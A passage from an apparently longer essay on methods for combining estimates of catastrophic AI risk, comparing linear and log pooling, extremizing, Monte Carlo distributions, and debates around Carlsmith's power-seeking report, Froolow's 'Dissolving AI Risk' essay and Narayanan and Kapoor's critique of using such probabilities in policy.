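Most people who write about AI risk already know roughly what each group thinks, so they can't choose how to weight the estimates without knowing which result their choice favors. They can ask a colleague who doesn't know the numbers to choose the weights, or write a rule for a different danger and then apply it to AI. In the XPT, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, although the gap was largest for AI. A writer who trusts experts on AI because they know their subject should therefore be ready to accept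 experts' higher figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases too.

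## Combining point estimates into one number

The three combined figures in that example differ because of their weights, but the choice of formula matters as much. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 0.38%, 3% and 25% is 9.5%, while the log pool, another standard formula, gives 3.3%. Both formulas are defensible, and each is exactly right under assumptions that the other violates.

### The formulas

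The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities:

linear pool = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The log pool is an average on the scale of odds. An analyst converts each probability p into odds o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

log pool = O / (1 + O)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as Neyman (2024) describes it in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Both formulas also work with unequal weights that add up to 1. The linear pool multiplies each probability by its weight, and the log pool raises each person's odds to the power of their weight. These two methods are by far the most studied, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

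With an even number of estimates, the median is the average of the middle two. A trimmed pool drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest estimates, then applies one of the other formulas to the rest.

Suppose five people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 90%. These estimates span almost six orders of magnitude, about as much as the middle 90% of the XPT's non-zero forecasts. Their odds are 1 to 999,999, 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9, and 9 to 1. The log pool takes the geometric mean of these odds, which is about 1 to 158, or a probability of 0.63%. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 20%, which is 32 times as high.

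| Rule | All five estimates | Without the 0.0001% | Without the 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 20% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Linear pool, trimmed by one at each end | 3.7% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Median | 1% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Log pool, trimmed by one at each end | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Log pool | 0.63% | 5.3% | 0.10% |

A writer who is free to leave out one "unserious" estimate can change the log pool by a factor of about 50, from 0.10% to 5.3%, and the linear pool by a factor of nine.

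### High outliers, low outliers and zeros

The linear pool of five estimates is always at least a fifth of the highest one, so the 90% estimate keeps it at 18% or more even if the other four are zero. The lowest estimate hardly affects the linear pool. If it fell from 0.0001% to 0.0000001%, the linear pool would still be 20%, but the log pool would fall from 0.63% to 0.16%. Cutting that estimate by a factor of 1,000 divides the log pool by about four, the fifth root of 1,000.

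The log pool is just as sensitive to estimates near 100% as to estimates near zero. If Yampolskiy's 99.999999% replaced the 90%, the log pool would jump from 0.63% to 14%, while the linear pool would rise only to 22%. Log pools of p(doom) are usually low because people who think the risk is negligible often give numbers like one in a million, whereas few worried people give 99.9999%.

A single zero makes the log pool zero, because the product of the odds is then zero. Seven XPT participants answered exactly zero for AI extinction by 2100, so the log pool of all the answers is 0%. Analysts usually drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, but with a replacement, the result depends on the number they choose. If a sixth person joined the five above and answered zero, replacing that zero with one in a million would give a log pool of 0.15%, while replacing it with one in a trillion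 would give 0.015%.

Outliers other than zero matter less in a large group. If 87 people say 1% and an 88th says 99%, the linear pool is 2.1% and the log pool is 1.1%. If the 88th person instead says one in 100 billion, the linear pool is 0.99% and the log pool is 0.79%.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the linear pool is safer when some sources are unreliable. One careless person among ten can move the linear pool by at most ten percentage points, but can move the average of the log-odds without limit. A reader replied with a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is then about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets a bargain, while the log pool is about 1 in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

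Another reader answered with a case where the tenth person is right. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out how unlikely a random match is and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same as in the lottery example, so no formula that uses only the estimates can get both cases right.

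### Geometric averages that don't add up

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities without first converting them to odds gives inconsistent results. For the five estimates, it gives a 0.39% chance of catastrophe. For the corresponding chances of avoiding catastrophe (99.9999%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% and 10%), it gives 62%, which implies a 38% risk. A writer could report a risk of 0.39% or 38% from the same estimates, depending on which set of probabilities they averaged.

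Dividing each figure by their total fixes this and gives 0.39 / (0.39 + 61.6) = 0.63%, the same result as the log pool. The shortcut causes less error when the estimates are all small, because the chances of avoiding catastrophe are then all close to 100%.

### Two kinds of consistency

Statisticians have tried to settle which formula is better by listing properties that a good one should have. The main argument for the log pool is that it has one of these properties, called external Bayesianity. If everyone agrees how strong a new piece of evidence is, a formula with this property gives the same answer whether the group's members update their estimates before pooling or pool first and update the result.

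Suppose two people estimate the risk at 10% and 0.1%, and a new safety test gives a result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Each person should multiply their odds by ten. The log pool of the original estimates is 1.04%, which becomes 9.5% after the update. Updating first gives 53% and 0.99%, and the log pool of those is also 9.5%. With the linear pool, the order changes the result, which is 35% if the estimates are pooled first and 27% if they are updated first.

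The linear pool is consistent too, as long as the weights can change with the evidence, which the comparison left out. The person who said 10% thought the alarming test result was more likely than the other person did, and so should get more weight once it occurs. Suppose the result had a 50% chance if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. The first person then gave it a probability of 9.5% and the second about 5%, so their weights should change from 50–50 to roughly 65–35. With those weights, the linear pool of the updated estimates is 35%, the same as pooling first and then updating.

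The linear pool has the advantage of giving consistent results when outcomes are split up or merged. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of permanent disempowerment, and another gives the reverse. Both put the chance of either outcome at 10.1%. The linear pool averages their estimates to 5.05% for each outcome, which also adds up to 10.1%.

| Method | Extinction | Disempowerment | Sum of the two | Pool of the answers for "either" |
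|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 5.05% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Log pool | 1.04% | 1.04% | 2.1% | 10.1% |

A writer who uses the log pool can cut the total risk by a factor of almost five by splitting the disaster into two parts before pooling. Scaling the pooled probabilities so they add up to 100% barely helps here, because the two parts still total only 2.3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues against this scaling, because it makes the figure for one outcome depend on which other outcomes the experts were asked about.

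*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that each formula has a property the other lacks and suggests that these properties may not be decisive. But for p(doom), the second property matters a lot. Published estimates mix extinction, disempowerment and smaller catastrophes, so an analyst who uses the log pool has to decide which outcomes to merge, and that decision can change the answer severalfold.

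### Using the pooled number to make a decision

The most practical objection to the log pool is about expected value, the average result weighted by probability. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. One expert puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, so the expected loss is about $5 billion and the safeguard is worth buying. The log pool is about 1%, so the expected loss is about $1 billion, which is less than the safeguard costs.

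If the second expert had instead said 0.0000001%, the linear pool would hardly change, but the log pool would drop to about 0.001%. An official relying on the log pool would refuse to spend the $2 billion even if the disaster would cost $100 trillion. That seems reckless when one of the two experts puts the chance at 10%.

The linear pool is the right method here if exactly one of the experts is correct and we have no idea which. There is then an even chance that the risk is 10%, so the combined estimate is at least 5%, however low the other estimate is. But if the second expert has inspected the system and knows something the first doesn't, 5% is much too high. Scientists sometimes report a probability like one in a billion from a model without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong, and an official should treat such a number with suspicion.

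Even when only one of the experts is right, pooling their probabilities first can give the wrong answer to a different question, such as how long the world can expect to last. Suppose the 10% and 0.1% are constant yearly chances of disaster. The first expert's figure implies an average of ten years and the second's implies 1,000, so the expected time is 505 years. Starting from the linear pool of 5.05% a year gives about 20 years, and starting from the log pool gives 96. It is safer to calculate the quantity that matters separately for each estimate and then average the results.

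### Extremizing

Sometimes a pooled estimate should be more extreme than any of the estimates that went into it. Suppose two specialists both start with an estimate of 0.1% for a risk. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the odds about tenfold, to a probability of 1%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would raise the odds about a hundredfold, to a probability of 9.2%. But the linear pool, the log pool and the median of the specialists' two estimates are all 1%.

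Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the formula for this case, where π is the probability that both people started from:

O = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

The same pair of published estimates can give very different combined probabilities, depending on where the two specialists started. If both had begun at 50% and each had found separate evidence that lowered their estimate to 1%, the combined probability would be 0.01% rather than 9.2%.

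Analysts seldom know the starting points or how much the evidence overlaps, so they use a cruder correction called extremizing. They raise the pooled odds to a power γ greater than 1, which pushes the probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites proofs that the linear pool is on average not extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, for a method similar to the log pool, that slight extremizing is more likely to improve a forecast than worsen it when forecasters have different amounts of information.

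The log pool is no longer externally Bayesian once it is extremized. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that the log pool has this property only if the weights add up to 1. With γ = 2 they add up to 2, so a group that updates on new evidence before pooling counts that evidence twice.

Choosing a value for γ is harder than justifying its use. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) derives a factor that depends on the number of experts, about 1.5 for five and 1.7 for a large group. The derivation assumes that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. The paper deals with estimates of quantities, so applying its factor to log-odds is an extrapolation. Their method also pushes the pooled figure away from a baseline, which doesn't have to be 50%.

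For the five estimates above, an extremizing factor of γ = 1.5 lowers the log pool from 0.63% to 0.05% if the baseline is 50%, but raises it to 1.6% if the baseline is 0.1%. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to set the baseline. The main reason for extremizing is that each person has separate evidence, and that reason is weak here because people who publish a p(doom) have mostly read the same arguments and one another's numbers.

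### Tests on questions with known answers

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. An extremized log pool beat several widely used methods, and even the plain log pool did better than the linear pool and the median. The best value of γ was between about 1.2 and 3.9. That range is narrow enough for ordinary political questions, but applied to the five estimates, it gives combined probabilities from 0.28% down to about one in 400 million.

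Forecasters later compared the formulas on resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The first test covered about 850 questions. The log pool beat the median, which beat the linear pool. Extremizing with γ = 2.5 made the log pool's forecasts worse by one of the two scores used. A rerun on 899 questions tried smaller factors and produced these scores, where lower is better:

| Rule | Brier score | Log score |
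|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log pool, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

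The log pool scored only slightly better than the linear pool. Its log score matches that of a forecaster who always gave 69% to the outcome that happened, compared with 68% for the linear pool. Extremizing both pools removes most of the difference, which suggests that the log pool scored better largely because its forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the linear pool's score more than switching to the log pool did.

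The benefit of extremizing may not last. The analyst chose the factors 1.60 and 1.55 because they worked best on these same questions, so their good results here don't show that they would work on new ones. Metaculus users were much too cautious before 2020 but much less so afterwards, which leaves less to correct. When another forecaster chose each factor using only the previous 100 questions, the extremized log pool did barely better than the plain one over the latest 200 or so questions.

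The unnormalised geometric mean of the probabilities did slightly better than the log pool in the first test, despite its inconsistency. Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often the events they were asked about would happen, and this method pulls forecasts down. Its advantage disappeared in a later rerun. The same method did much worse when applied to the chance that each event would not happen.

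None of these tests closely resembles the problem of combining p(doom) estimates. They could only use questions that had resolved, and about 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved as yes. The Metaculus analysis also used a scale from 1% to 99%, so it could not represent the superforecasters' 0.38%, let alone one in a million. Between 10% and 90%, the linear and log pools usually differ by at most about three percentage points. The tests therefore show which formula does slightly better when the choice hardly matters, but the choice matters a lot over the range that p(doom) estimates cover.

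#### What theory adds

The two pools are the ends of a continuous family. A generalized mean of order r raises each probability to the power r, averages the results and takes the rth root:

M = ((p₁^r + p₂^r + … + pₙ^r) / n)^(1/r)

An analyst does the same for the chance that the event doesn't happen, then scales the two results to add up to 100%. The formula gives the linear pool when the order r is 1 and approaches the log pool as r approaches 0.

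Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, proved that only orders from 0 to 1 always do at least as well on the log score as the individual forecasts do on average. Negative orders can fail badly where forecasters disagree, and orders above 1 can fail where they agree. In tests that combined image and text classifiers, the best order was 0.3 to 0.5 for pictures of skin conditions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews, and 1.2 to 1.6 for a set of everyday images. Neither the linear pool nor the log pool was best in every test.

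This result rules out some strange formulas but doesn't settle the argument about p(doom). For the five estimates, an order of 0.5 gives just under 10%, and varying the order between 0 and 1 can produce any figure from 0.63% to 20%. The guarantee is also modest, because beating the average individual is easy when some individuals are wildly wrong.

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* links the choice of formula to the choice of score. A forecaster who sees estimates of 10% and 50% could pick one at random. The linear pool, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement over picking at random under the Brier score, and the log pool, 25%, does so under the log score. Changing a forecast from 1% to 0.01% can change the log score a lot but barely changes the Brier score. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has a reason to prefer the log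 pool, although on Metaculus the log pool did better on both scores.

### Matching the formula to the estimates

Tammet and colleagues ask what situation would make each formula exactly right. The linear pool is right if the estimates describe alternative cases and only one applies. Multiplying people's odds and correcting for their starting point is right if they have independent evidence and a common starting point. The log pool is right if everyone is reporting the same evidence, or if two people have each exaggerated their log-odds by a factor of two.

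They also simulated how much money a gambler loses by betting on forecasts from the wrong formula. When two sources had independent evidence, a gambler using the linear pool had about half as much money after ten rounds as one using the right formula. When only one of two readings of a question applied, a gambler using the log pool lost just 1 or 2% over ten rounds. The loss would be far larger for estimates as far apart as the five above, where the two pools differ by a factor of 32.

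For some problems, no way of averaging the estimates gives the right answer. For example, Alice, Bob and Carol are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and each looks only at their own. Alice and Bob each say there is a 50% chance that Carol has the king. Either of them would have said 0% if they held it, so Carol must have it. The right answer is 100%, but any average of their two estimates is 50%.

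For AI risk, the linear pool fits best when the estimates come from incompatible worldviews that each have a fair chance of being correct. The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were a bit like this because they disagreed about whether theory or past trends should count for more. The log pool fits better when people have weighed the same evidence carefully and are used to small probabilities. The median is a reasonable choice when some answers are probably careless and nobody can tell which, although it would stay at 1% if the five people's 10% became 80%. Extremizing needs a record showing that the same kind of forecaster has been too cautious on the same kind of question, and no such record exists for human extinction.

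A typical collection of p(doom) estimates fits none of these descriptions neatly. It contains careful forecasts, guesses and slogans from people who share some evidence and disagree about the rest. An analyst can defend the linear pool (20%), the median (1%) or the log pool (0.63%) of the same five estimates. Calculating all three and publishing the one that suits the argument is motivated selection, as is quoting one of the five estimates and leaving out the others. Selecting the method is harder to spot because every estimate is included and the arithmetic is correct.

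As with the weights, choosing the formula before doing the calculation is of limited help, because anyone familiar with these formulas can already tell that the linear pool will be the highest and that a few tiny estimates will make the log pool much lower. The choice should therefore be based on where the estimates came from.

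## Using full probability distributions

Every formula in the previous section turns several single numbers into one. An analyst can instead publish a full distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. For AI risk, people usually build one with a Monte Carlo simulation, a calculation that a computer repeats thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs:

1. Split the disaster into steps that must all happen, and estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.
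2. Give each step a range of possible probabilities, and decide how likely each value in the range is.
3. Draw one value at random for each step and multiply them.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and publish all the results.

Full probability distributions often span several orders of magnitude, and readers can see both ends. But each distribution has several averages, and the best-known simulation of AI risk led to an argument about which one to believe.

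### The Fermi paradox

That simulation copied its method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox, which the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950, is that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy has so many stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that it comes from multiplying single best guesses.

Suppose the chance of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies had no civilisations.

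They also collected published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. They drew each factor at random from the published values and multiplied the draws. The results had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and 30% were below one. When they used their own distributions instead, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and 52% were below one.

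The average number of civilisations in the nine-factor example is still 100 with random draws. The answer changes because the question is whether any civilisations exist, and a draw that gives a million of them does not offset a draw that gives none.

### Carlsmith's six steps and his reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) multiplies six probabilities. The first four, described earlier, are 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%. The fifth is a 40% chance that AI systems go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is a 95% chance that, if they do, it is an existential catastrophe. The product is about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to over 10%.

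Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the steps, and their products ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Drawing values at random narrowed that range a little, because random draws rarely give the lowest value at every step. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Joseph Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, asked reviewers to assess his report and published their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The first 12 reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.8%. Thorstad, the critic of calculations about future lives, gave the lowest estimate, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave one of the highest. Their probabilities for the six steps of the report's argument show where they disagreed.

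| Step | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 75% | 77% | 1.03 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones | 0.1% | 75% | 750 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.5% | 95% | 190 |
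| This is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Product | 0.00002% | 44% | 2 million |

The two men agree about when the technology will arrive and how bad losing control would be. Nearly all of the two-million-fold gap between their estimates comes from their disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could stop a dangerous system. Evidence on those two questions could narrow the gap, but evidence about timing would barely change it.

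### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 a charitable fund called the Future Fund offered prizes for essays that changed its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence at 15% if someone builds such a system. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry by a health economist who posts as Froolow, applied Sandberg and colleagues' method to a version of Carlsmith's steps.

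Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten (Alexander's blog), LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginal experts. The survey left out Carlsmith's question about timing and added one about whether people would deliberately tell the AI to do something catastrophic. Froolow averaged the answers to each question with the log pool and multiplied the six averages, which gave 18.7%. When the same people were asked directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%.

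Froolow's simulation then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. Each took one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second and so on, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Their log pool was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure.

The result is so much lower than 18.7% because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. If four steps get 60% and a fifth gets 10%, the product is 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% at the sixth step would not raise it.

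### Is the answer 1.6% or 9.7%?

Readers of the essay replied that the risk was the ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts, which was 9.7%. They pointed out that the 1.6% figure contradicts the essay's own distribution. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

Suppose the probability of some event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25% and the log pool is 9%. A bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't is worth taking at 25% but not at 9%. The mean is the right figure to use here, because over 100 separate bets of this kind the event should happen about 25 times, for a profit of about $500.

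Froolow replied that the log pool is a reasonable default for combining forecasts, and it did slightly better than the linear pool on resolved questions. The essay also cites Alexander's illustration in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none.

However, the chance of seeing none in Alexander's example is 50%, which is the ordinary mean of 0% and 100%. Sandberg and colleagues also got their 21% by averaging, in their case the chance of an empty galaxy in each simulation. Their simulation produces a number of civilisations, which they still have to turn into a probability, whereas Froolow's produces a probability of catastrophe directly, so the last step is to average.

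The choice between 1.6% and 9.7% therefore depends on what the 5,000 numbers are. If each is the risk in a possible world, as the essay describes them, the overall risk is their mean. If they are forecasts, the log pool is defensible, but they do not show that we probably live in a low-risk world. It then also makes more sense to pool the forecasts of the 42 real people. When Froolow multiplied each person's own answers and pooled the results, the log pool was 2.3%.

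The mean of the synthetic forecasts doesn't require a simulation. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Froolow checked this at a reader's request and got 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%.

### An example with three factors

Suppose a disaster requires three independent steps, each with a median probability of 10%. The uncertainty about each step is lognormal with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the draws fall between 3.2% and 32%. The median of the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Its standard deviation is 0.5 × √3, or 0.87 orders of magnitude. For a lognormal distribution,

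mean = median × exp(s² / 2)

where s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here 0.87 × 2.3, or about 2. The mean is therefore about 7.3 times the median, or 0.73%. It is higher than 84% of the individual results, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the highest 5% of them.

About 2% of the draws for each step are above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. Counting those draws as 100% lowers the mean to 0.57%. That is still nearly six times the median of 0.1%, so a writer can quote whichever figure suits their argument.

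Suppose each step is uncertain by a full order of magnitude, with the same median of 10%. The formula gives a mean of 284%, which is impossible for a probability. With the cap, the mean is 2.6%, more than four times what it was before. If the analyst had fixed the mean of each step instead of the median, the extra uncertainty would have left the overall mean unchanged and lowered the overall median. Greater uncertainty can therefore raise or lower the headline estimate, depending on what the analyst holds fixed.

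### What the distribution adds to the mean

A single decision about a one-off event, such as whether to take a bet at given odds, depends only on the mean of the probability distribution. The rest of the distribution matters when someone could learn more before deciding.

The $2 billion safeguard from the previous section would prevent a $100 billion disaster, and it was worth buying when the risk was equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If a test could reveal the true risk, the government would buy the safeguard only if the risk was 10%. If the risk was 0.1%, it would skip the safeguard and accept an expected loss of $0.1 billion. The average cost would fall from $2 billion to $1.05 billion, so the test is worth up to $950 million.

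If the risk were known to be exactly 5.05%, the mean would be the same but the test would be worthless. Froolow recommends spending much more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low. This example supports that advice, even though 1.6% is the wrong headline figure.

### Correlated steps

In 2015, Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination by treating six hurdles as if clearing one barely changed the odds of clearing the next. titotal doesn't blame Silver for splitting the campaign into stages. A long nomination process hurts outsiders, and a forecaster who ignored that would have overrated earlier candidates who briefly led the polls, such as Herman Cain.

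Even if every probability takes the earlier steps into account, a simulation can still mislead if it draws each step's probability from a different person, because people who are optimistic about one step are often optimistic about the others. Suppose one person says 20% at all six steps and another says 90%. Their products are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If the simulation picks one of their two answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.8%, because most of the combinations contain several 20% answers.

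The same thing happened to a lesser degree in Froolow's survey. The mean was 17.3% when each respondent's answers stayed together and 9.7% when answers were mixed across respondents, although missing answers may explain some of the gap. Froolow lists correlation as one of the essay's main weaknesses and calls the method "incredibly brittle" to it.

Suppose the uncertainties in the three-factor example are perfectly correlated, so that a high draw for one step means equally high draws for the others. The median remains 0.1%, but the mean (with the cap) rises from 0.57% to 5.1%. Whoever writes the simulation has to choose how strongly the steps are correlated, and seldom has data to base the choice on.

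### Choosing the steps

People are often reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so adding steps to an argument tends to lower the product of their probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters about Carlsmith's six steps. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports that they put the chance of all six happening at 1%, but multiplying their medians for the individual steps gives 0.2%. This fivefold difference is large, even though a product of medians can differ from the median of the products.

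Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. One possible reason is that a disaster can happen without passing through every step. Carlsmith says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points to his 5% estimate to allow for this.

The AI researcher Nate Soares, who gave the estimate of over 77%, objected to the direction of the list because he thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. Someone who tends to answer "80%" for each of six conditions would get a 26% risk of disaster if disaster requires all six, but a 74% risk if survival requires all six.

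Multiplying the probabilities of six steps can produce a low number even when those probabilities contain no information. If each one is a random number between 10% and 90%, their product averages 1.6%. The match with Froolow's headline figure is a coincidence, because that figure is a different kind of average.

An analyst can also lower an estimate by defining the disaster narrowly, as a reader warned in a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Froolow's respondents gave an average probability of 62.5% that nobody would deliberately tell the AI to do something catastrophic. They thought such misuse quite likely, then, but in the model it is one way of avoiding the out-of-control disaster. Froolow says clearly that the 1.6% covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, so a writer who quotes it as the total risk from AI leaves out misuse.

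### Spread of opinion and invented tails

The range of people's opinions about the risk can differ from the range of risks that each person considers possible. Suppose Ann thinks humanity's survival depends on something as unpredictable as a coin toss. Ben thinks it's equally likely that making AI safe is easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk. Both would answer 50% on a survey. A simulation based on answers from 42 people like Ann would look identical to one based on answers from 42 people like Ben, even though research could reveal much more about the risk if Ben is right than if Ann is.

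To tell them apart, a survey has to ask each person for a range. Froolow deliberately asked for single numbers, and some respondents explained that a single number did not fit their views, which had two peaks.

The tails (extreme ends) of a distribution usually rest on the least evidence. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life begins on habitable planets a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which implies about a 16% chance that life begins on fewer than one such planet in 10⁵⁰. They give reasons from chemistry for a very wide range, but no observation could support so precise a claim. Their conclusion holds even if the numbers change a lot, because once life is rare enough to leave the observable universe empty, making it rarer does not affect the result.

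Estimates of AI risk are more sensitive to the tails. The mean depends on the high tail, as the three-factor example shows, and the log pool depends on the low tail. Only 10 of Froolow's 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%. When a reader asked about outliers, Froolow removed the most extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, and the log pool rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow had also counted answers of 0% as 1%, and a smaller replacement would have lowered the log pool.

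### Which number goes in the headline

A full distribution makes it hard for a writer to quote one end of a range while hiding the other. But someone still has to choose a headline number, and the same 42 people's answers support at least six different ones.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Log pool of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 1.6% |
| Log pool of each person's own answers, multiplied | 2.3% |
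| Mean of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 9.7% |
| Mean of each person's own answers, multiplied | 17.3% |
| Log pool for each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Log pool of direct answers about the overall risk | 23.2% |

The highest figure is about 14 times the lowest. Almost every respondent's own overall estimate was above the headline figure of 1.6%. The Future Fund had said that an estimate below 3% would greatly change its plans. The 1.6% is below that threshold and the 9.7% is not, which gave a contestant a reason to prefer the log pool. But Froolow called the preference for it weak, urged readers to look at the whole distribution and published the spreadsheet. Critics used that distribution to show that 1.6% was too low, which they could not have done if the essay had given only its headline figure.

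## Rules for citing and reporting estimates

The strictest proposed rule is to keep these probabilities out of government policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, but not to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that citing a probability nobody can explain doesn't give them one.

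### The case against using the numbers

A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to a set of similar past events, called a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from them whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

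A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases. Scientists have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often a catastrophic one happens. AI risk depends on technology and politics, which no theory predicts nearly as well.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only ask people to trust their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record is almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing reliably that the first forecaster scores better would take about a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

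Those figures overstate the difficulty, because they come from comparing total scores, in which rare events hardly count. An examiner could instead look only at the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 1% is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 unrelated events will happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. But a forecaster who passes this test on floods and coups may still be wrong about AI, so the objection about reference classes remains.

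Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the forecasts to be too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI will change the world, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to round up. That reason is weak for extinction, because no one would be alive to score the forecast.

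They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for deciding who has to justify a law, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the companies building the technology carry the burden would look instead for reasons the forecasts might be too low.

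Gold goes further and asks AI companies' staff to stop giving such numbers in public. Gold thinks they should explain how things could go wrong instead. The Center for AI Safety's short public statement in 2023 similarly warned of extinction without giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "admirably blunt", although they strongly disagree with it.

### What officials would use instead

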